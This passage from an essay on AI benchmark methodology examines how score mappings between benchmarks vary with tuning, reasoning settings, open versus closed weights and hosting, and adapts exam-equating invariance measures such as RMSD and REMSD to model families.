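Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Under direct evaluation, the rankings also disagreed strongly among models of the same family, so restricting a sample to one family would not have solved the problem. The Qwen models include base and instruction-tuned models from several generations, and their preparation may have been very different.

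Zhang and colleagues checked whether tuning makes models look alike and creates agreement unrelated to their original abilities. They used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. For base models, perplexity before tuning predicted the rankings after tuning well, with an average τ of 0.78. This is good evidence that the tuned rankings reflect something already present in the base models. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, which they attribute to instruction tuning making perplexity less reliable.

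The size of the improvement may differ on other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Nearly all the benchmarks they kept score a model by the probability it assigns to each answer, and none involves long agentic tasks. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes high agreement more likely both before and after tuning.

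A more basic objection is that the tuned scores describe a model's potential rather than the performance of the model people use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend direct evaluation for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. Their method suits someone choosing a base model to adapt, but it doesn't help predict how a released chatbot will do on Y, because that mapping has to account for the chatbot's unequal preparation for X and Y.

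The method also needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and permission to tune the model, which some commercial providers don't readily give. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers for this restriction, but it still limits researchers whose samples include those models.

### Training a model to reason

Developers turn a base model into a reasoning model by training it further, often on mathematics. The effect on other skills can depend on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics questions in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

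| Version of Qwen3-14B | Average of four mathematics tests | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 69.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 70.0 |

The two trained versions are 4 points apart in mathematics and nearly 28 points apart on IFEval. A smooth curve predicting IFEval from mathematics would have to be extremely steep to come close to both. Supervised fine-tuning raised one score and lowered the other, while reinforcement learning changed almost only the mathematics score.

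The supervised version also scored 2.3% on a test of spotting made-up claims and 1.7% on a test of questions in conversation, though the base model scored only 10% on the conversation test. Scores this low suggest that the model had partly stopped answering in the expected format, which is easier to repair than lost knowledge.

Huan and colleagues also found, across more than 20 released reasoning models, that those trained with reinforcement learning kept or improved their other skills more often. The released models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence, although it covers only one base model. A label such as "reasoning model" is therefore not specific enough to use for correcting a score mapping.

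### Reasoning switched on and off

Many recent models let the user switch reasoning, usually called "thinking", on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so comparing them separates the effect of reasoning while answering from the effect of training. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) includes four such pairs, tested on 41 new problems from college courses (many of them mathematical), 57 prompts with checkable instructions, and 39 questions about obscure facts. The table gives the change in percentage points when thinking is on.

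| Model | College problems | Following instructions | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +16.5 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5.5 | +1.3 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.6 | +13.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.1 | +3.5 | +3.8 |
| Average | +7.2 | +3.4 | +2.3 |

On average, scores rose most on college problems and least on facts, but the four models' scores changed in different directions. The tests are small, and one question is worth about 2.5 points in the college and fact columns, so several of these changes could be chance. Claude's gain on college problems and Gemini's gain on instructions are large enough to be more convincing.

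Larger comparisons also find that thinking has a small average effect on factual recall, but that the effect varies widely between models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 models with and without thinking on a test of factual knowledge. Thinking helped 18 of them, and the average change was +2.3 points, with a range from −11.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to +17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper attributes most of the losses to models declining to answer more often. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) examined individual trivia questions and found that thinking recovered some missed answers but also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

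Thinking can change which prompts a model passes while barely changing its total score. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on IFEval. Thinking lowered the pass rate by only 0.55 to 3.52 points, yet 10% to 20% of prompts changed between pass and fail. Thinking helped with instructions that require planning, such as an overall count or structure, and hurt with those that require an exact local form. Four Hunyuan models showed the same contrast, although their total scores rose. A new version of IFEval with a different mix of instructions could therefore give a different mapping for reasoning models, even if it were equally hard for non-reasoning models.

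The effect of thinking also depends on the details of the task in other tests of instructions and text. In *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which asks models to follow instructions that go against their training habits, Qwen3 models did better with thinking on. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters and found that thinking could lower Qwen3.6-27B's scores. It made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on tasks where that model already scored close to the maximum.

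Specialist training can also change the effect of thinking. On HealthBench Hard, thinking raised the general Gemma model's score by 0.85 points. KMed-31B's developers trained separate thinking and non-thinking versions, whose scores differed by 9.61 points. A correction for thinking estimated on general models would have been far too small for KMed-31B.

### Predicting reasoning models from non-reasoning ones

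FlagEval's scores can be used to test roughly whether a line fitted to non-reasoning models also works for reasoning models. Across the nine non-reasoning models in its tables, scores on college problems and scores on obscure facts have a correlation of only 0.11, partly because the college scores cover a narrow range, from 41% to 57%. A line fitted to predict college scores from fact scores is therefore almost flat and predicts about 48% for every model.

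Thirteen reasoning models, each at its highest effort setting if it has several, average 61% on the college problems, 13 points above the fitted line. This excludes three models because formatting failures may have lowered their college scores. Some of the gap arises because the reasoning models include stronger models, such as GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3. The four pairs that compare the same model with reasoning on and off avoid that problem, and they gained 7 points.

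The reverse prediction, from college scores to fact scores, has almost no average error. The non-reasoning line predicts an average of 64.6% for the reasoning models, and their true average is 65.0%. But its typical error for an individual model is about 10 points, hardly better than the 12 points from guessing the group's average each time. The fitted slopes also differ, at 0.23 among the non-reasoning models and 1.03 among the reasoning ones. The slope of 0.23 is very uncertain because it comes from nine models in a narrow range, so these data are not enough to tell whether the true slopes differ.

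### Effort settings as data points

Some models offer several levels of reasoning effort, so a researcher has to decide whether to plot one point per model or one per setting. FlagEval, for example, tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini at four settings each.

| Effort | GPT-5, college problems | GPT-5, facts | GPT-5-mini, college problems | GPT-5-mini, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 40.9 | 74.4 | 40.2 | 59.6 |
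| Low | 69.5 | 82.7 | 59.1 | 60.3 |
| Medium | 76.2 | 84.0 | 69.5 | 64.1 |
| High | 75.6 | 84.0 | 73.8 | 64.7 |

More reasoning helps a model solve problems but can't supply facts the model never learned. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini tied on college problems and were 15 points apart on facts. With more effort, both improved by about 34 points on college problems, but GPT-5 gained only 10 points on facts and GPT-5-mini 5.

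The slope across one model's settings is therefore much flatter than the slope across models. For every extra 10 points on college problems, fact scores rise by about 2 points within these two models and by about 10 points across the 13 reasoning models. These are the within-group and between-group slopes of a pooled regression that groups settings by model. Adding the other settings of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B brings the total to 21 points and lowers the fitted slope from 1.03 to 0.78. Keeping one point per model but using the lowest setting for those three lowers the slope further, to 0.65, so in these data the choice of setting affects the slope even more than the number of points does.

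When calculating the margin of error, five effort settings of one model count as much closer to one point than to five. They share the same weights, so if those weights store unusually many facts, all five points tend to lie above the line. If the errors at different settings have a correlation of 0.8, five settings give as much information about the average distance from the line as 5 / (1 + 4 · 0.8), or about 1.2, independent models. For GPT-5, medium and high effort are almost the same point anyway.

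Keeping only one setting per model also discards information. GPT-5's college scores span 35 points across its settings, more than the whole range among the 13 reasoning models, and someone who buys GPT-5 at minimal effort gets a very different product from someone who buys it at high effort. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should define and justify their unit of measurement instead of choosing it case by case. The right unit here depends on the question. For predicting Y for a new model, one point per model is sensible, at a setting that matches how people will run the new one. Predicting how more effort will change the scores of a model already on the plot requires its several settings and a separate intercept for each model. In both cases, resampling whole models gives a fairer margin of error than resampling settings.

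The reasoning-effort setting should also be the same on both axes. If a researcher takes GPT-5's college score at high effort and its fact score at minimal effort, the model is plotted almost 10 points too low. Taking the best score on each benchmark separately, as Epoch AI does for its index, can create a similar mismatch if the best setting differs between benchmarks. More reasoning can also lower a model's score. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models simple counting questions padded with irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer, although models kept high accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks. When the padding was computer code, o3 improved with more effort while Claude Opus 4 got worse.

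Effort can also change how often a model declines to answer. GPT-5-mini left 33% of the factual questions unanswered at low effort and 9% at high effort. The share of all questions it answered correctly rose from 60% to 65%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 89% to 71%. Counting unanswered questions as wrong therefore gives a positive slope across its settings, while excluding them gives a negative slope between low and high effort.

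## Open and closed weights

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers. If open-weight and closed-weight models follow different curves on a plot of Y against X, the cause must be something that tends to accompany openness, such as how developers train the models or how evaluators run them. Among leading models, openness also correlates with the developer's nationality, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. Some developers release both kinds. Google publishes the weights of Gemma but not Gemini, and Alibaba publishes those of many Qwen models but not Qwen3-Max. Comparing one developer's open and closed models would hold nationality and some training methods constant, although the open ones are often smaller.

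### Two collections of models

The Open LLM Leaderboard contains only open-weight models, so nobody can use it alone to check whether a relation fitted to its scores also holds for closed models. Many of its models are fine-tuned from a few base models. All the models on the leaderboard have scores on the same six benchmarks, and the sizes of most are known.

Epoch AI's collection has far fewer models, most of them recent and many of them closed. Its coverage of each model is uneven. For example, it lists Claude Opus 4.6 at five levels of thinking, and it lists Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, separately for one of the companies that host it. Epoch AI estimates the computing power used to train Kimi K2.5 and several other open models, but it gives no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. A researcher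 can therefore control for size or training compute among open models but not when comparing them with closed ones, so an apparent effect of openness could be an effect of scale.

One way around this is to predict scores from other scores instead of from compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 open base models from 21 families. They proposed that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into skills, but that models with the same skills get the same scores, whatever their family. They fitted a mapping to models weaker than GPT-3.5, most of them open, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from simpler benchmarks. Direct tests of whether a mapping from open models holds for a closed one are rare. This one is encouraging, but it depends heavily on a single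 closed model from 2023.

### How evaluators run the models

A scaffold is the software that runs an AI agent and gives it instructions and tools. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. A difference of that size between two models could therefore come entirely from their scaffolds.

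Hosting is a bigger problem for open models because many companies host the same weights, and some do it badly. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, through different hosts and found that scores differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts cut answers off early or returned errors, and one ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so a model scored the same at all three levels. Hosts were noticeably worse at serving a newer model than an established one. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids in its published scores, so the differences are larger than they would be in those scores.

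Hosting errors can make the fitted relation appear to fail. Evaluators with private benchmarks often use a host other than the model's developer to avoid revealing the questions to the developer. If the developer reports the model's score on a public benchmark X, and an evaluator measures its score on a private benchmark Y through a faulty host, the model's point falls below the curve even though its ability is the same.

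CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, avoids this by running open models on its own servers. It checks the setup by reproducing the developer's score on GPQA Diamond, and it gives every model the same scaffold and token limits on agent tasks. However, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, the closed models ran without their system-level safeguards during capability tests, so the public versions might refuse more tasks and score lower. In the same assessment, mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

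How a model is hosted can also determine which scores are available. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few tests because of how the evaluators had to host the model. Its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is based on one benchmark with 41 tasks, while the estimates for other models are based on several benchmarks.

### Lags on public and private tests

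Most comparisons report how many months open models lag behind closed ones. These lags are indirect evidence about how scores on X relate to scores on Y. Suppose the best closed models move up a single curve of Y against X over time. An open model on that curve would match the same closed model on both evaluations, so its lag would be the same on both. If it matches a closed model from 4 months ago on X but one from 8 months ago on Y, it lies below the curve.

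The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several more measurements of the lag. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), a post by the people who run WeirdML, has the broadest comparison of public and private tests.

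| Source | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek, for its V4 Pro model | about 2 |
| CAISI | CAISI's own choice of benchmarks, for V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI | CAISI's benchmarks, for GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, for GLM-5.2 | 4 |
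| AISI | Long simulated cyberattacks, for GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | General index (ECI) | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber version of the index | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 |

An extra lag of 4 months is large. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models on its general index at 4 months, or 8 points. At that rate, 4 extra months would correspond to about 8 more points on the index, or about 16 percentage points in the middle of WeirdML's fitted curve.

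*How far behind are open models?* sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. Its public and private benchmarks also differ in ways other than secrecy. All three benchmarks it classes as reasoning tests are private, so open models may lag on reasoning rather than on private tests as such. Developers supplied many of the scores on the public benchmarks, including about 70% of those on GSM8K. Some private benchmarks may also favour closed models, because OpenAI has access to most FrontierMath problems and closed models receive ARC-AGI questions through their developers' services.

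According to the post, six of its 17 benchmarks have cleanly comparable scores from one independent evaluator. Three are public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons). Comparing lags on only those six would avoid self-reported scores but would not remove the differences in subject or hosting.

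AISI designed both its short tasks and its simulated attacks, so secrecy doesn't explain its results. On its 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated attack. Open models may therefore be weaker at long tasks than one would expect from their scores on short ones. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them, and says that its setup probably underestimates open models slightly.

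### Three models on CAISI's benchmarks

The table compares CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two closed models, which allow a closer look at the mapping. PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a public set of hacking challenges, and ARC-AGI-2 is the successor to ARC-AGI.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) |
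|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 32% | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | Private | 44% | 41% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 46% | | 63% |

V4 Pro nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the science benchmarks and beats it in mathematics, but trails by 14 to 17 points on the last three benchmarks. The gap on those three is still larger on the logit scale, which corrects for scores flattening near 100%. V4 Pro trails by 0.6 to 0.7 on them, compared with 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.1 on GPQA Diamond.

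Contamination of public tests can't be the whole explanation either, since V4 Pro also does poorly on the public hacking challenges. DeepSeek left all three benchmarks out of its own report. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, so part of the difference between the 2-month and 8-month lags may come from DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks.

Comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini is more informative about the effect of open weights. The two models score within 3 points of each other on five of the six benchmarks they share in the table, including PortBench. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini as a cost reference based on its price and public scores, so the selection did not guarantee a match on PortBench. If V4 Pro's weak PortBench score were due to its open weights, a closed model with the same SWE-bench score should have done better.

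The two CAISI reports together include seven models with scores on both SWE-bench Verified and PortBench. For the five closed models, the regression line has a slope of 1.8 and the correlation is 0.74.

| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Points above or below the closed models' line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 89.6 | 80.1 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87.1 | 60.7 | −12 |
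| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81.0 | 78.0 | +16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79 | 60 | +1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73 | 41 | −7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75.3 | 41.7 | −10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.6 | 43.8 | −5 |

The two open models fall 5 and 10 points below the line, but these misses are unremarkable because a prediction from only five scattered data points has a standard error of about 15 points. The closed models differ more from one another. Opus 4.8 scores 6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points lower on PortBench. For this pair of benchmarks, an indicator variable for the developer might correct a larger error than one for open weights would.

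Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of openness. The results do suggest another explanation for the longer lags on fresh tests. Open models are usually compared with the very best closed ones, and cheaper closed models may fall behind on the same tests. Narrower training could produce this pattern in both groups. *How far behind are open models?* speculates that developers of open models focus more on benchmark-like tasks, while large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from customers. Checking this would require testing more mid-level closed models on the same private benchmarks as the open ones.

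A score of 74% on SWE-bench Verified is still weak evidence that an open model will match the leading closed models on other tests, especially if test preparation or selective reporting has raised the score. Anyone predicting an open model's score on a private test should fit the relation to both open and closed models of similar overall ability, and include a recent private benchmark as a predictor if one is available.

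### A minor component of SWE-bench Verified

Open and closed models differ slightly in which individual tasks they solve. Sha and Zhao ran a principal component analysis on which of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks each of 134 agents solved. The first component accounts for 50.5% of the variance and has a correlation of 0.999 with the overall solve rate. The second accounts for 7.3% and separates pre-2025 agents from later ones. The third accounts for only about 2% and separates agents that use open-weight models from those that use proprietary ones.

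Principal components are uncorrelated with one another, so the third has almost no relation to an agent's total score. Among agents that solve the same number of tasks, it describes which ones they solve. An open-weight agent and a proprietary one with equal totals would tend to solve slightly different tasks.

Although this component accounts for only 2% of the variance, it typically changes an agent's chance of solving an individual task by up to about 7 percentage points, compared with up to 36 for the first component. This is because a pass-or-fail result has a variance of at most 0.25, and 2% of that is 0.005, which has a square root of 0.07. The changes nearly cancel across the whole benchmark, but they wouldn't on a new benchmark made up mostly of tasks that favour proprietary agents. There, the gap between proprietary and open-weight agents could reach several points.

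The 2% also does not measure the total difference between open and proprietary agents. If proprietary agents solve more tasks overall, that difference appears mainly in the first component.

The third component may not appear in another sample. Sha and Zhao repeatedly split the models tested on BigCodeBench into halves and found that the first component was clearly reproducible, the second marginally so, and the later ones unstable. The component could also partly reflect scaffolds, since each entry on SWE-bench Verified is an agent that combines a model with a scaffold. This would happen if teams using open-weight models tend to choose different scaffolds. Running open and closed models in the same scaffold, then repeating the analysis on separate halves of the models, would test both possibilities.

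## Testing whether a mapping is the same in every group of models

Exam boards have long had to ask whether one score conversion suits every group of test-takers. A large exam has many versions, called forms, and some are slightly harder than others. Equating converts scores on a new form to the scale of an old one, so that users can treat the two as interchangeable. Testing specialists expect an equating to show population invariance, meaning that the conversion fitted to any group of test-takers is the same as the one fitted to all of them. Their measures of how far a conversion departs from invariance also work for families of AI models.

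### Why equating requires invariance and prediction does not

Suppose a score of 30 on the new form corresponds to 32 on the old form among men and to 30 among women, and the exam board converts it to 31 for everyone. Men would do better to take the old form and women the new one, so the scores would not be interchangeable. Moses lists invariance across groups as one of six requirements for equating. The others are that both forms measure the same thing, that testing conditions are the same, that both forms are equally and highly reliable, that the conversion works in both directions, and that test-takers of any ability have no reason to prefer one form.

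Prediction doesn't require the mapping to be the same in every group of models. A regression estimates an average for a stated population, and that average can be right even if every model family differs from it.

Unless X and Y are perfectly correlated, families with different average scores can share a regression line or a linear link, but not both. Suppose two families follow the same regression line, the overall correlation is 0.9, and family B averages one standard deviation higher than family A on X. Family B then averages 0.9 standard deviations higher on Y. A shared linear link would require a difference of one standard deviation, so the families' links are about 0.1 standard deviations apart. A failed test of linking therefore doesn't prove that a prediction will fail.

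### RMSD and REMSD

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced two measures of how much links differ between groups. The root mean square difference (RMSD) applies to a single score x:

RMSD(x) = √( Σ w_j · [e_j(x) − e(x)]² ) / sd_Y

Here e_j(x) is the link fitted to family j, e(x) is the link fitted to all models, and the weights w_j add up to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation of Y makes results comparable across tests. An RMSD of 0.15 at a score of 70 means the families' conversions of 70 typically differ from the all-model conversion by 15% of Y's standard deviation.

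The root expected mean square difference (REMSD) summarises the whole range. It averages the squared gaps over the distribution of X before taking the root:

REMSD = √( Σ w_j · average over x of [e_j(x) − e(x)]² ) / sd_Y

In the two families of three models each, Y falls as X rises within each family, but family B scores higher on both. At an X score of 65, family A's linear link gives a Y score of 62.5, family B's gives 72.5, and the pooled link gives 67.5. Each family's link is 5 points from the pooled link, and dividing by the standard deviation of Y, 13.15, gives an RMSD of 0.38. Averaging over all six X scores gives a REMSD of 0.52.

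Exam boards compare these values with a "difference that matters", which is half of a reported score unit. On an exam reported in whole points, rounding alone introduces errors of up to half a point. The board divides this half point by the standard deviation of Y to put it on the same scale as RMSD. This threshold is only a convention, and Puhan, Larkin and Rupp (2006), in *Subpopulation Invariance of Equating Functions*, point out that scores of 150.4 and 150.6 differ by less than half a point but round to different whole numbers, which can decide whether someone passes.

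For AI benchmarks, the smallest error that would change a decision is a better threshold than half a unit. Leaderboards often report tenths of a percentage point, so half a unit would be 0.05 points, far less than the random error in most scores. If that smallest error is 2 points, the threshold in the example is 2/13.15, or 0.15, and the pooled link clearly fails.

REMSD also depends on how the X scores are weighted. In von Davier and Liu's *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* (2006), a collection of exam studies, Robert Brennan notes that Dorans and Holland seem to prefer weighting by the X scores of all test-takers, while he and Michael Kolen prefer weighting each group by its own scores. The value of 0.52 uses the scores of all models, so it includes the gap for family A at an X score of 90, which is 30 points above the score of that family's best model. If each family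 is weighted only by its own models' scores, REMSD falls to 0.18. For existing models, 0.18 is the better guide, but 0.52 matters if family A's next models might score 90.

Dorans and Holland also give a shortcut that assumes all the links have the same slope. For two equally weighted families it is

REMSD = ½ · | gap_Y / sd_Y − gap_X / sd_X |

where the gaps are the differences between the families' average scores. This needs no fitted link for each family, which is useful when families are small. In the example, the gaps are 25 points on Y and 30 on X, or 1.90 and 1.76 standard deviations, so the shortcut gives 0.07. It misses most of the problem because each family's link has a slope of 0.5 while the pooled link has a slope of 0.77. The same six models thus produce values of 0.07, 0.18 and 0.52, and a REMSD means little unless the researcher states the weights and the type of link.

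### Why correlations need checking too

RMSD can be zero even when two families follow opposite relations, because linear links always slope upward. Suppose the models in family A score (40, 50), (50, 55) and (60, 60) on the two evaluations, and those in family B score (40, 60), (50, 55) and (60, 50). Both families have the same averages and spreads, so their links are identical and RMSD is zero at every score, even though the correlation is +1 in family A and −1 in family B.

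Brennan recommends checking how well a link reproduces individual scores as well. For a linear link, the typical error is

sd_Y · √( 2(1 − r) )

For family B this is 8.2 points, although its Y scores range over only 10 points.

Dorans and Holland showed that, when the links are parallel, the same expression without the factor sd_Y is an upper limit on REMSD. The limit is loose. It is 0.45 at a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation would have to exceed 0.998 to guarantee a REMSD below 0.05. Even a very high correlation between two benchmarks may therefore not show whether their mapping is the same in every family.

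### Exams that pass and fail

Advanced Placement (AP) exams let American secondary-school students earn university credit. In von Davier and Liu's collection, Alina von Davier and Christine Wilson linked the 45 multiple-choice questions of the 2003 Calculus AB exam to those of 2001, using data from more than 300,000 students. Men scored about 0.29 standard deviations higher than women on the questions common to both years, but REMSD was 0.026 to 0.028 with three linking methods, below the threshold of 0.047.

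The gaps at some scores were larger than the average. With one linear method, the links for men and women differed from the pooled link by up to 0.7 points near the top of the scale, where there were few students. When von Davier and Wilson added the free-response questions, the gaps reached about 0.6 points at some middle scores, though the REMSD was again below the threshold. Earlier research on the same exam had found that the link between the 1998 and 1999 forms differed by sex enough to affect grades, while the link between the 1999 and 2000 forms did not. Passing the test for one pair of forms therefore doesn't guarantee that the next pair will pass.

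Group differences can also depend on the type of question. Shear, in *Gender Bias in Test Item Formats*, found that American boys did relatively better on multiple-choice questions and girls on written-answer questions in three rounds of the international PISA tests. Dorans (2003), in *Population Invariance of Score Linking*, reports that AP exams can reuse only multiple-choice questions to connect one year with another, because the free-response questions become public immediately. Reused questions of one type may not show how groups differ on the other type.

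The clearest failures come from linking tests of different skills. Mei Liu and Paul Holland, also in von Davier and Liu's collection, used three years of data from the American law school admission test, with over 40,000 test-takers each year. The test has two sections on logical reasoning, one on reading and one on analytical reasoning. They linked these sections to one another and calculated RMSD with the shortcut formula, giving each group equal weight.

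| Link | Correlation in year 1 | RMSD by sex | RMSD by ethnic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logical section to the same questions in a reordered test | | 0.008–0.010 | 0.023–0.042 |
| One logical section to the other | 0.73 | 0.013–0.018 | 0.024–0.086 |
| Logical reasoning to reading | 0.71 | 0.022–0.059 | 0.042–0.085 |
| Analytical to logical reasoning | 0.55 | 0.065–0.118 | 0.126–0.195 |

Short sections contain a lot of random error, which lowers all the correlations. Correcting for it raises the correlation between the two logical sections to about 0.98, but the correlation between analytical and logical reasoning rises only to about 0.73. RMSD was much larger when the sections measured different skills, and differences in reliability had a smaller effect.

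### Why different mixtures of skills fail

The example of two tests that mix knowledge and reasoning explains this pattern. A group's mapping shifts by (v − w) · (k − r), where v and w are the weights on knowledge in Y and X, and k and r are the group's average abilities in knowledge and reasoning.

Dorans, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*, demonstrated this with simulated tests of 80 questions, each of which required one of two skills. Test X had four questions on the first skill for every one on the second. The simulation included three groups of 100,000 test-takers, with these average abilities in standard deviations:

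| Group | First skill | Second skill | Shift when Y reverses the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.06 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The last column follows from the formula. If Y has one question on the first skill for every four on the second, the middle group's shift is (0.2 − 0.8) · (0.15 − 0.25), or 0.06. The simulated links matched this pattern. The low and high groups had nearly the same link despite their difference in ability, while the middle group's link was visibly higher. When both tests had the same mixture of skills, the link between underlying scores was the same in all three groups, whether the two skills correlated at 0.95 or 0.50. A benchmark that tests several skills can therefore have an invariant mapping to a new version of itself, provided the new version keeps the same balance of skills.

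How recently people studied a subject can also change a link. In von Davier and Liu's collection, Nancy Petersen describes a biology exam whose links differed between students tested in May and those tested in December. Most of the May students were finishing a biology course, whereas most of the December students had last studied biology two years earlier. Links from two May groups were similar to each other, as were links from two December groups.

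### Chance differences between small families

Even with hundreds of test-takers, a link can appear to differ between groups by chance. Puhan and colleagues studied a certification test for teachers of Spanish, on which Hispanic candidates scored more than one standard deviation above the others. On a form with 815 candidates, of whom 136 were Hispanic, the link for Hispanic candidates differed from the pooled link. The difference was smaller on another form with 1,952 candidates. They suggest that chance may partly explain the first result. But the second form also shared more questions with its predecessor than the first did (52 compared with 22), which should have made its link more accurate.

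von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008), in *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*, calculated how uncertain these measures are. On a licensing exam with more than 10,000 candidates, RMSD between the sexes never exceeded 0.05, below the threshold of 0.07. But the 95% confidence interval extended above the threshold at most scores, so the data did not establish invariance across the range. The standard error of REMSD was 0.10 with a sample of 500, 0.06 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 2,500. With 500 candidates, it was larger than the threshold itself.

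Each candidate took only one form of that exam. AI models usually take both benchmarks, which reduces the chance variation in Y − X because an unusually strong model raises its family's average on both. The remaining chance variation is easy to estimate for the shortcut formula. Suppose two families of n independent models come from the same population, with both scores measured in standard deviations. The average of Y − X in each family has a variance of 2(1 − r)/n, so half the difference between the families has a variance of (1 − r)/n. The typical REMSD from chance alone is therefore √((1 − r)/n).

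| Models per family | r = 0.70 | r = 0.90 | r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With five models per family and a correlation of 0.9, one should expect a REMSD of 0.14 even if the families don't differ. Fitting a separate slope to each family adds variation. So does counting several fine-tuned versions of one base model as independent.

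### Shuffling labels and resampling families

One can judge whether a REMSD is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the family labels many times, recalculating the REMSD each time, and counting how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. The six models in the reversed example can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so one can try them all. The REMSDs range from 0.03 to 1.13. The real value is 0.52, and seven of the ten, including the real one, are at least that large, so the p-value is 0.7.

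This test does not detect anything unusual about two families whose scores lie exactly on two separate falling lines. It has little power with six models, and linear links ignore the direction of the relation. Fitting a separate regression line to each group and measuring the remaining error works better, because only the true grouping leaves no error. Even then, the p-value is 0.1, the lowest possible with ten groupings. With five models per family, there are 126 possible groupings, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.008.

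Shuffling family labels across the whole range of X scores also removes any difference in average ability between families, and that difference alone can make their fitted mappings differ. To test whether family helps predict Y once X is known, a researcher should shuffle labels only among models with similar X scores.

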